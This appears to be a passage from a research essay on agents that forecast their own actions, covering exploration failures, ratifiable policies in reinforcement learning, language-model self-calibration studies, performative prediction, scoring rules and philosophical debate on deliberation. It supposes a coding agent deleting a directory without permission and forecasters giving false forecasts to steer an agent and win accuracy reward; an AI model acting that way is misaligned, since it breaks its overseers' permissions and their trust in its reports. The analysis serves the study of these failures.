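Suppose the agent takes the five 99% of the time, and the market's forecast that it will do so is 0.99. On an ordinary day it gets 5 + 99 = 104. On a day when it explores, it takes the ten and gets 10 + 99 = 109, because the forecast is still 0.99. The agent learns that the ten is worth 5 more and switches to it. The forecast then falls to 0.01, and the agent gets 10 + 1 = 11 on most days. When it now explores by taking the five, it gets 5 + 1 = 6, so the ten still looks better by 5. The agent therefore keeps taking the ten and earns about 11 a day instead of about 104. Its estimates match what it got for each bill, but it has no estimate of what it would get if it regularly took the five.

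The result depends on the predictor knowing no more than the agent. If the predictor could tell which days the agent will explore, then exploring by taking the five would bring the large reward, and the agent would learn to take it. The same problem arises between players. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it, and both start out cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent does not predict this and cooperates, so the agent gets a higher reward and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection.

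The exploration rule can also do harm when a predictor is perfect. In a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, the predictor fills the box only if the agent would leave the thousand dollars behind on seeing it full. An agent that often saw a full box would become almost certain that it leaves the thousand. That certainty triggers the exploration rule, which makes the agent take the thousand. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so after a limited number of full boxes the agent sees only empty ones.

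### Exploring early

The forum post *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent whose exploration others can predict. Such an agent would learn what happens when it reliably takes an action. But if its own market can also predict the exploration, the market's estimates for the actions the agent won't take are again undefined or poor.

The post gets around this by having the agent decide early. The agent runs its market for a short time, explores and chooses based on that early state, and then lets the market keep running. The exploration is still unpredictable to the early market, so the estimates stay sound. Other agents who think for longer can predict it, so the agent learns how they respond to what they foresee. An agent that stopped thinking early would be less intelligent, so the agent uses the early market to choose a policy for acting on the later market's results, instead of choosing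 an action directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such policy is to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the opponent's.

Early exploration doesn't remove the difficulty. Once the later market incorporates the early market's choice, it gives the other actions a probability near zero, and its estimates for them are as unreliable as before. The early market may not have learned enough to choose well. According to the post, the agent should decide at the earliest stage when it can do so sensibly, but nobody has defined "sensibly" here.

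### What a reward-trained agent can settle on

Similar limits apply to machine-learning methods that don't use logic. A value-based reinforcement learner keeps an estimate, Q(a), of the reward that follows each action a. It updates these estimates from experience and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. In one example, a self-driving car tries driving carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which days, so they behave the same way every day, and the trial favours careful driving. Once they know that every car of this type is careful, they may cut in front of it, and its journeys take longer than the trial suggested.

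Bell and colleagues prove that if the policy of such a learning agent settles down at all, it settles on a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which every action the agent still takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate in the long run and that it takes the action it estimates to be best more and more reliably. For the usual learning methods, the first assumption requires the agent to keep trying every action.

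A ratifiable policy need not be a good one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box. The second box always contains 5. Taking only the closed box therefore yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. Since taking both yields 5 more for any given p, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns just 5 because p is then 0. Always taking only the closed box would earn 10, but a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on that policy.

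Without endless exploration, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's estimates are accurate for the actions it keeps taking and that those actions are equally good. It places no limit on how good the abandoned actions might be. Any policy of always taking the same action meets these conditions, including always taking only the closed box and always taking the five-dollar bill. Exploration rules out always taking the five-dollar bill, but in Newcomb's problem it also rules out the best policy, which is always taking only the closed box.

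Bell and colleagues use an old puzzle to show that some learners never settle on a policy. A man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, while Death, who can predict his policy, waits in the city he is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't do this, so its policy never converges. In a version with unequal payoffs, learners that chose more randomly at first did reach the ratifiable policy in simulations, if they reduced the randomness slowly enough.

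These results cover agents that learn a value for each action. For reinforcement learning in language models, developers typically use policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of an output directly according to its reward. Bell and colleagues leave those methods to future work. The model still has to try different outputs, however, because an output it never produces during training never earns a reward.

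### Which premises hold for language models

An agent can keep undervaluing an untried action if it starts with too low an estimate of how an attempt would go, uses that estimate to decide whether to try, and gets no other evidence about attempts it doesn't make. This can happen without Löb's theorem or the void bet. Neither applies directly to language models, because the models do not choose by searching for proofs about their own code and traders do not set their probabilities.

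In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether a model's forecast of its own success matches what it chooses to attempt. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for writing a Python function. The model earned $1 for a correct function and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each contract, it gave its probability of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers selected tasks so that each model could solve half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. They ran 512 sequences, covering every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

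To maximize expected profit, an agent should accept whenever its probability of success, p, is above one half, since the expected profit is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. All the models behaved roughly as if they had a cut-off for their estimates of p, and these cut-offs predicted most of their decisions. The cut-offs showed risk aversion, so a model might decline a contract even when it estimated p to be above one half. These results support but don't establish the premise that the estimate determines whether the model tries. The model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so the forecast may have influenced the decision, or both may have had a common cause. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting.

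As the theory requires, declining a contract also cut off the evidence. A model learned whether its code would have been correct only if it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting most contracts and by the fifth was accepting about half, which raised its profits, but it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Since half the tasks were solvable and it accepted about half, for every contract it accepted and failed there was about one it declined and could have completed. Its transcript recorded the failures but not the missed successes. The instructions also favored declining, since they warned the model that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence but gave no matching warning about declining too much.

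Nine contracts provide little evidence, and a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. In a new session with no record of the old one, the model makes the same forecasts whether or not it tried the task before. Lasting correction has to come from training, where developers can assign a task however low the model's forecast is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches the outcome. In text-based household tasks, the trained agent got better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, without becoming less successful at them. It did not clearly get better at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. The method needs an outcome to compare with each forecast, so it can correct a low forecast only if the agent attempts the task anyway.

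### Forecasts that are mostly too high

In most of the forecasts that researchers have measured, models overestimate their success, so the premise that the estimate starts too low does not hold. On 1,140 Python tasks, every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same error in newer models, which estimated their chances on command-line tasks before taking any action. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

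An agent should find it easier to correct a forecast that is too high than one that is too low. Suppose an agent attempts only tasks on which it gives itself at least an even chance of success. It estimates its chance at 70% on one task where the true chance is 30%, and at 30% on another where the true chance is 70%. It tries the overrated task, fails more often than it expected, and can lower its forecast. It never tries the underrated task, so that forecast stays at 30%. If the agent learns well from what it tries, most of its remaining errors will be forecasts that are too low.

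Current models do not learn that well from their results. In the contract experiment, every model still put its average chance of success above 50% after a run in which it could not do about half the tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Barkan and colleagues had models fix faults in real software over many steps and asked for a new forecast after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

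A failure in the context may even encourage a model to try again, which is close to the opposite of failing once and never retrying. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small models are to repeat a tool call that has just failed. Leaving the failure in the context made repetition more likely in every model tested, apparently because the models could copy the text of the failed call. Telling them not to repeat themselves did not solve the problem.

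Forecasts that are too high on average can still include some that are too low. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models forecast success on 100 software tasks, then sorted the forecasts by outcome. Of the forecasts for failed attempts, 62% had put the chance of success at 70% or more, while 11% of those for successful attempts had put it below 30%. Overconfidence was the more common error, but an agent that followed those low forecasts would have skipped tasks it could do.

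Three quarters of the way through a run, Claude Opus 4.5 had become too pessimistic on average, putting the chance of success at 17% when the true rate was 27%. Its forecasts fell by about as much on runs that went on to succeed as on runs that failed. A developer who used them to stop failing runs early would therefore also have stopped many that were going to succeed, and would never have seen how those ended. A separate copy of the model made these forecasts after reviewing the work so far, which may be why they fell during a run while the Sonnet models' forecasts about their own work rose. Kaddour and colleagues did not test whether an agent gives up when its own forecast drops.

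### Evidence of tasks left untried

Agents sometimes act when they should hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task where the agent should act and another where a single changed detail makes acting wrong, such as a conflict between two records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that they could not rebook it. An agent could also fail a pair by holding back when it should act, but the benchmark does not test whether a low forecast of success was the reason.

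Models also differ in how soon they give up. *Hell or High Water* (2025) gave agents problems that they could not solve with the functions available. Llama 3.3 was much more likely to stop before its budget ran out, while Qwen 2.5 generally failed to recognise that the task was impossible. Stopping was the right choice here, so the result does not show that Llama quits tasks it could finish.

The closest parallel to the agent that never goes left comes from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose reward rates are unknown. Suppose the better arm gives a reward 60% of the time. It fails on both of its first two tries in 16% of games, and a player who then switches to the other arm may never return. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that researchers use the term "suffix failure" for cases where a player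 never chooses the best arm from some round onwards.

Language models often commit to one option before testing the alternatives enough. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model assigned each of 50 consecutive tasks to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, the models tended to pick one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard exploration algorithm mostly chose the better agent but still checked the other. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that models often settled early on a worse option when they weren't told to explore.

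Training for reward can make this worse. The agents in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) lost less reward overall after training on bandit problems, but they abandoned the best arm for good more often than the untrained model. In a single game, they chose the best arm either almost always or very rarely. An agent can therefore have good average results even if it stops trying the best arm in some games.

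Language models are not the only players that commit to an arm early. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found little difference between people, language models and standard algorithms with two arms. With four arms whose rewards changed over time, people did best, and both the models and the algorithms did much worse. In bandit experiments, a player undervalues an arm after a few unlucky tries, whereas in the theory, Garrabrant's agent may undervalue going left without ever having tried it.

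Indirect evidence also suggests that models can do more than they would attempt unprompted. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, built a program that keeps a language model working on a mathematical proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. After each failed submission, a summary step discourages the model from giving up. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the program settled eight of 236 problems listed as open. Those eight proofs do not show that the model would have given up without the encouragement, since the program also gave it useful tools and a lot of time. To find out, researchers could run the same program without the encouragement, let the model decline problems, and then make it attempt a random sample of those it declined.

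## Forecasts of one's own action that change the action

An agent that avoids an action gets no evidence about it, but even an agent with plenty of evidence sometimes cannot tell which forecast it should have made. Suppose the coding agent writes down the probability that it will run the delete command without asking, and the number stays in its context while it works. A developer repeats the session a thousand times and finds that the agent runs the command without asking about as often as it predicted. But a different forecast might have changed how often the agent did this, and been just as accurate.

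### The response function

Suppose an agent states a probability p that it will take an action, and then takes it with probability f(p). The agent's response function f is flat if the forecast has no effect on the action, rises with p if the forecast is self-fulfilling, and falls if it is self-refuting. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasters whose statements affect the outcome in this way. If f is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes behaviour jump, there is at least one fixed point, where f(p) = p. For a single yes-or-no act, we can see this by plotting f against the diagonal line where f(p) = p. The curve cannot start below 0 or end above 1, so it starts on or above the diagonal, ends on or below it, and must meet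 it somewhere. There is exactly one fixed point if any change in the forecast changes the act's probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change.

If f jumps, there may be no fixed point. For example, a contrary agent might run the command if it forecasts a probability below one half, and otherwise leave the directory alone. Any forecast below one half is wrong because the agent then always runs the command, and any other forecast is wrong because the agent then never runs it. If the agent's behaviour instead changed steeply but smoothly around one half, the curve would cross the diagonal and an accurate forecast would exist.

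### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers study this effect as performative prediction, in which a published or deployed forecast changes the distribution that it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it expects to default, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result when someone deploys a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point Z. They then define two ways in which a model can be best:

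- θ is performatively optimal if it minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z comes from D(θ). Each candidate model faces the data that it brings about itself.
- θ* is performatively stable if θ = θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z comes from D(θ*). All candidates face the data that θ* brings about, and none does better than θ*.

For an agent's own act, θ is the stated probability p, and under D(θ) the agent acts with probability f(p). The optimal forecast has the best expected score, including any gain from changing the agent's own behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the scoring rule is strictly proper, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief.

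Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stability is much easier to check. A developer can test whether 0.6 is a fixed point by having the agent state 0.6 in many sessions and counting how often it acts. Testing whether 0.6 is optimal also requires knowing how the agent behaves after every other forecast.

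Perdomo and colleagues also study repeatedly retraining a model on the data that its previous version produced. For an agent predicting its own act, this means stating p, observing how often it then acts, and stating that frequency next time, so each new forecast is f of the last one. Their theorem requires a loss that is smooth and strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at least as sharply as some parabola. Retraining converges to a single stable point whenever ε is below γ/β, where β measures the loss's smoothness, γ its curvature, and ε how strongly the data respond to the model. With a squared-error loss and one yes-or-no act, β and γ are equal and ε is the largest absolute slope of f, so retraining converges if that slope is below 1.

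Retraining can fail when the action responds more strongly to the forecast. With f(p) = 1 − p, 0.5 is a fixed point, but an agent that starts with a forecast of 0.8 will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. The contrary agent alternates between 0 and 1 because it has no fixed point.

The theorem also assumes that the response stays the same over time, so that deploying the same model twice has the same effect. This is a strong assumption for a language model because the same weights produce both the forecast and the act, so training the model to forecast differently may also change how it responds to its forecasts. The result applies more directly to an agent with fixed weights that updates a stored estimate of its own behaviour.

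### An optimal forecast that is wrong

Suppose the agent's response function is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. It acts 30% of the time after forecasting 0 and 80% of the time after forecasting 1. Setting 0.3 + 0.5p equal to p gives the only fixed point, 0.6.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The expected loss is

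f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p² = 0.30 − 0.1p

The expected loss falls as p rises, so a forecaster that minimises it will forecast 1, even though the agent then acts only 80% of the time. The expected loss at that forecast is 0.20, compared with 0.24 at the fixed point.

The expected Brier loss is the sum of an error term, (p − f(p))², and an unpredictability term, f(p)(1 − f(p)), which is largest when f(p) is 0.5. For a forecast of 0.6, the error is 0 and the unpredictability is 0.24, so the loss is 0.24. For a forecast of 1, the error is 0.04 and the unpredictability is 0.16, so the loss is 0.20. The exaggerated forecast has a lower loss because it makes the agent more predictable, which outweighs the added error.

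If the agent instead keeps revising its forecast to match how often it acts, the forecast converges to the fixed point, 0.6. Starting from a forecast of 1, the agent observes that it acts 80% of the time and forecasts 0.8. It then acts 70% of the time and forecasts 0.7, followed by 0.65 and 0.625. Each revision halves the distance to 0.6, as it also does when the forecast starts at 0 and rises.

Training procedures differ in whether they give the forecaster credit for changing the outcome. Ordinary gradient training takes the observed outcomes as given and moves the forecast towards them, so if it converges, it does so at a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcome it produces. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways a forecaster could still come to exploit its influence. For example, it might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or learn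 to predict from historical data and then generalise to a setting where it knows that its forecasts affect the outcome.

### Two forecasts that are both right

Now suppose f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. An agent would have this response function if it drew three independent yes-or-no answers, each "yes" with probability p, and followed the majority. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the agent starts with a forecast of 0.6 and keeps re-estimating:

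0.600 → 0.648 → 0.716 → 0.803 → 0.899 → 0.972 → 0.998

Starting from 0.4, the forecasts move to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and on towards 0. A forecast of exactly 0.5 stays there, but any slight change moves it towards 0 or 1. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are attracting, and the one at 0.5 is repelling. A fixed point attracts nearby forecasts if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, and repels them if the slope is steeper. Here the slope is 0 at 0 and 1, and 1.5 at 0.5.

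The agent can therefore truthfully forecast that it will certainly run the command, or that it certainly won't. Both forecasts have a Brier loss of zero, so the agent can't choose between them on accuracy alone. More data won't help, because each forecast produces data that confirm it. If the agent re-estimates its forecast from those data, the result depends on where it starts, and an agent that starts at 0.51 ends up running the command every time.

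When fixed points score differently, the one with the better score may not lead to the better act. If the fixed points were 0.3 and 0.9, 0.9 would have the better Brier score because an act that happens 90% of the time is easier to predict, whether the act is deleting a directory or making a backup. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between others never has the best score among them. They suggest that re-estimation may be safer than optimising the score, because it doesn't select a fixed point for any purpose. But it also doesn't protect an agent that starts near a bad one.

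### Can a better scoring rule help?

Any strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score, can reward a forecast that isn't a fixed point, like the exaggerated one in the first example. For each such rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function that dampens changes and has a single fixed point, but where some other forecast scores better. If f is a smooth function drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions there is zero probability that an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, using response functions that, as in the first example, move the true probability part of the way towards the forecast.

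The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the action. Under the Brier score, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times the distance between the forecast and one half. If the slope in the first example were 0.2 instead of 0.5, with the fixed point still at 0.6, the best-scoring forecast would be about 63% and the agent would act about 61% of the time. The error also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened, so a forecast of 1 risks an infinite penalty. With the original slope of 0.5, the best-scoring forecast under this rule is about 82%, and the agent acts 71% of the time.

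For a yes-or-no act, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, but the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. No proper scoring rule gives such a guarantee when there are three or more outcomes, as there are for an agent that might delete the directory, ask first or skip the task.

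Another approach is to remove the reward for being predictable. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring a forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the error term alone. For n sessions that follow the same forecast p, in which the agent acts a fraction q of the time, the estimate is

(q − p)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

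In the first example, this averages 0.04 for a forecast of 1 and 0 for a forecast of 0.6, so the forecaster does best by telling the truth. The method needs at least two sessions after the same forecast, which is easy to arrange for software. But in the example with three fixed points, all three get a perfect score, so the agent still has no reason to prefer one over the others.

These results take f as given, but an agent that still cares about its score when it acts may also change f. After forecasting p, its Brier loss will be (1 − p)² if it acts and p² if it doesn't, so acting lowers its loss by 2p − 1. If it forecast 0.9, acting lowers its loss by 0.8, which gives it a reason to act in addition to any it already had. Rewarding an agent for accurate self-prediction can therefore make its forecasts self-fulfilling, even if they did not affect its actions before.

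*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) considers a crowdsourcing worker who must predict when she will photograph a certain place, and who controls when she does it. If she is paid by a strictly proper scoring rule and acts in her own best interest, her actions will match her prediction, assuming she is right about outside events such as the weather. This is because, however she plans to act, the prediction that matches her plan pays best. The requester gets an accurate forecast, but the payment may have influenced when she takes the photograph.

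### Forecasts conditional on an action

Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. The same numbers can describe a coding agent that rereads its instructions whenever it predicts a more than 70% chance that it will delete the directory without permission. It deletes the directory 20% of the time if it rereads them and 90% if it doesn't. No forecast is accurate, because any forecast above 70% lowers the deletion rate to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger the rereading, so the agent deletes the directory 90% of the time.

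The agent can avoid this by making two forecasts, one for each thing it might do next: "If I reread the instructions, 20%; if I don't, 90%." Both are accurate, and they stay accurate whichever way the agent goes. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast target of this kind forecast-invariant. In symbols, with F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

If we know only which variables can affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is provably guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast F can affect the outcome Y only through the action A (that is, when A separates F from Y).

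This condition is hard for a language model to meet. If the words "If I don't reread, 90%" stay in the context, they may directly affect the later deletion as well as whether the agent rereads. The developer could prevent this by removing the forecast from the context and keeping only the choice of whether to reread. The action must also be described in enough detail, because "Run the command" covers running it with or without a backup. An agent that forecasts "If I run it, nothing will be lost" may see no need to make a backup, and so make the forecast false.

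Even when the condition holds, an accuracy reward can encourage dishonest forecasts, because the forecasts determine which action the agent takes. Suppose the agent picks the option with the lower forecast chance of deletion. If the forecasts are honest, the agent rereads its instructions and the expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster instead gives rereading a 95% chance of deletion, the agent doesn't reread, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The forecast for the option taken is accurate, and the false forecast is never tested because the agent doesn't reread, as with the untried actions discussed earlier. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of manipulation in general.

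They do offer a fix for cases where the agent picks the option that its forecasts rate best. The developer can reward the forecaster for good outcomes, in this example for each session without a deletion. The forecaster then earns less if it misleads the agent into a worse option. Many inaccurate forecasts would still lead the agent to reread, so the developer also adds a bonus for accuracy, small enough that the forecaster never gains by steering the agent to a worse option. This requires the developer to specify how good each outcome is, which Hudson notes is often difficult.

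### Competing forecasters

Hudson's own solution avoids this by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the agent towards a more predictable option, because this raises every forecaster's accuracy score equally. The agent takes the most favourable forecast it receives for each option and then chooses the best option.

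If both forecasters falsely claim that rereading leads to deletion 95% of the time, the agent doesn't reread, and their scores cancel. But either forecaster can do better by giving the true figure of 20%. The agent then rereads its instructions, and the honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16, while the other's is about 0.72. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium, a state in which no forecaster can gain by changing its forecasts alone. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the agent takes its best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other options, but small errors there may not be penalized. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind achieve this.

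The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* tests the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models that could profit from their influence became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept rising. The forecasters can be two slightly different outputs of one model, and in the simulation this setup also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. But the theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Hudson has not yet tested the method outside a toy environment.

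Zero-sum scoring can also correct the first example, which involves no conditional forecasts. Let two forecasters state p₁ and p₂, and suppose the agent responds to their average. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster's expected advantage is

(0.6p₁ − 0.5p₁²) − (0.6p₂ − 0.5p₂²)

which is largest at p₁ = 0.6 whatever the other says, so both report the fixed point. With f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, however, both forecasters saying 0 is an equilibrium, and so is both saying 1. Competition makes the forecasts honest, but it does not settle what the agent will do.

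### The forecast that conditioning leaves out

To forecast whether it will delete the directory, the agent needs to know how likely it is to reread its instructions. If that probability is r, then

P(delete) = 0.2r + 0.9(1 − r)

The conditional forecasts are 0.2 and 0.9, and neither depends on the agent's forecast of r. That forecast can still affect r, and conditioning on rereading would not help, because the probability that the agent rereads, given that it rereads, is always 1. Conditioning removes the forecast's effect on what follows from an action, but not its effect on which action the agent takes.

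A forecast of an agent's action does no harm if something else determines the choice. Hudson uses such a forecast to shorten the search through a long list of options. One forecaster predicts which option the agent will choose, and competing forecasters then compare that option with all the others as a group. If the predicted option is poor, it loses the comparison, which lowers the first forecaster's accuracy.

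An agent whose choice responds to its own forecast has no such check. Suppose that after forecasting a probability r of rereading its instructions, it rereads them with probability 3r² − 2r³. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are then both accurate, and repeated revision moves nearby forecasts toward them. If the agent forecasts 0, it never rereads its instructions and deletes the directory 90% of the time; if it forecasts 1, it always rereads them and deletes the directory 20% of the time. Rereading is better according to its conditional forecasts, which are the same in both cases, but the agent will reread only if it uses them to choose between forecasting 0 and 1.

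## Treating a decision as a belief that makes itself true

If the coding agent forecasts that it will reread its instructions because rereading is better, it seems to have made a decision by adopting a belief. Some decision theorists think all decisions could work this way. Others deny that an agent can forecast a choice it is still making.

### Can a deliberating agent forecast its choice?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) starts from the weaker thesis that the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing the agent is certain of rules that option out. He then uses bets to argue for the stronger thesis. Suppose the coding agent prefers asking first to deleting the directory, and somebody offers it a bet that pays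 $1 if it asks.

1. The agent controls both whether it takes the bet and whether it asks.
2. At any price below $1, its best plan is to take the bet and ask. At 99 cents, it does what it wanted to do anyway and gains a cent.
3. Its fair price for the bet is therefore the full $1.
4. If an agent's probability for an event is its fair price for a $1 bet on that event, the agent is certain that it will ask.
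5. Deleting is then not a serious possibility, so by the weaker thesis it is not an option.
6. Only asking is left, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

The same would happen in every decision, since the agent's options would shrink to those it already rates best. Levi gives up the probabilities to avoid this, though he does not say that an agent who has them contradicts itself. The agent may have them as long as it doesn't use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they are then useless for deliberation.

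Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* reconstructs a different betting argument, made by Spohn. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose the agent values asking 5 units more than deleting, and someone offers it bets that it will delete. If a bet costs 94 and pays 100, the agent should take it and delete, because the net gain of 6 outweighs the 5 units lost by not asking. If a bet costs 1 and pays 5, the agent should refuse it, because the net gain is only 4. Yet the refused bet costs 20% of its prize, and anyone who would pay 94% of the prize for a bet on deleting should be glad to pay 20%. The agent therefore has no consistent betting rate for deleting, and if probabilities are betting rates, it has no probability for deleting either.

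In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects both arguments' assumption that an agent's probabilities are its betting rates. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. The price he would pay for that bet therefore doesn't measure how confident he was before anyone offered it. Offering an agent a bet on its own choice likewise interferes with the probability the bet is meant to measure.

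Levi also argues that a rational agent that assigns probabilities to its own options must be certain it will choose rationally, and so must rule out the worse options in advance. Hájek replies that rational agents can doubt their own rationality. Even an agent that is certain it will choose rationally may not yet know which option is the rational one, and it deliberates to find out. He adds that an agent can be certain it won't do something and still be able to do it. A diner who is certain she will order red wine could still order white.

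Spohn had a simpler argument too. To choose, an agent needs to know what each act would lead to and how much it would like the result, so a probability for the act itself has no use. James Joyce accepts this point about the calculation but sees no reason to ban the probabilities. Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, quotes his reply, which rests on a general formula for the expected value of an act A:

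Exp(A) = Σₛ P(s ‖ A) · u(A, s)

Here P(s ‖ A) is the probability of state s if the agent does A, and u(A, s) is the value of the result. The agent's probability of doing A does not appear on the right-hand side. Joyce concludes that an agent can assign a probability to doing A without being tempted to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A", which he calls a fallacy.

Banning these probabilities would also affect other beliefs. Hájek imagines a twin who he is sure will choose as he does. If he can't assign a probability to his own choice, he can't assign one to his twin's. In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent believes that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and that each of the two possible predictions comes true 99% of the time. Let x be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box and y the probability that the predictor expects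 this. Then

x = 0.99y + 0.01(1 − y) and y = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)

The only solution is x = y = 0.5. Rabinowicz points out that conditional probabilities like these can commit an agent to a probability for its own act, in this case 0.5. Levi accepts this consequence and denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem.

Liu and Price argue that much of this dispute is about words. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent's beliefs about its own act need not follow the evidence it had beforehand, because the decision supplies new evidence. Liu and Price say that this is in effect Levi's thesis. Joyce's agent predicts its choice if any probability it assigns to the act counts as a prediction, but not if a prediction must rest on prior evidence.

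Some theories of choice also use such probabilities. Hájek cites Brian Skyrms, who models deliberation as an agent revising forecasts of its own choice. The agent starts with a probability for each option, raises the probabilities of those that look better than its present mixture, and recalculates until the probabilities settle.

### When the forecast changes what is best

Joyce's formula keeps the forecast from affecting the choice only if the results are equally good whatever the forecast was. Askell's counterexample is Bob, who does the opposite of what is predicted, as the contrary agent did, because he enjoys it. A machine predicts his behaviour with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions, but once he sees them, no prediction can be right. It does not seem fallacious for Bob to consult the prediction, since defying it is part of what he wants. Bob could also make the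 predictions himself, if he is good at predicting his own behaviour and likes to do the opposite.

Askell concludes that deliberation limits prediction, which is a weaker claim than Levi's. Even someone with full information about an agent that never chooses at random cannot always predict what the agent will do. This lets an agent forecast most of its own choices, but unlike Levi's thesis, it also applies to outside observers. The argument has the same structure as the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Askell is not very worried by the limit, because it arises only when the prediction affects the action being predicted.

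### Predicting a decision and making one

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes prediction from decision by the question each answers. When I predict, I use evidence to answer whether I will do something, while when I decide, I use reasons for and against doing it to answer whether to do it.

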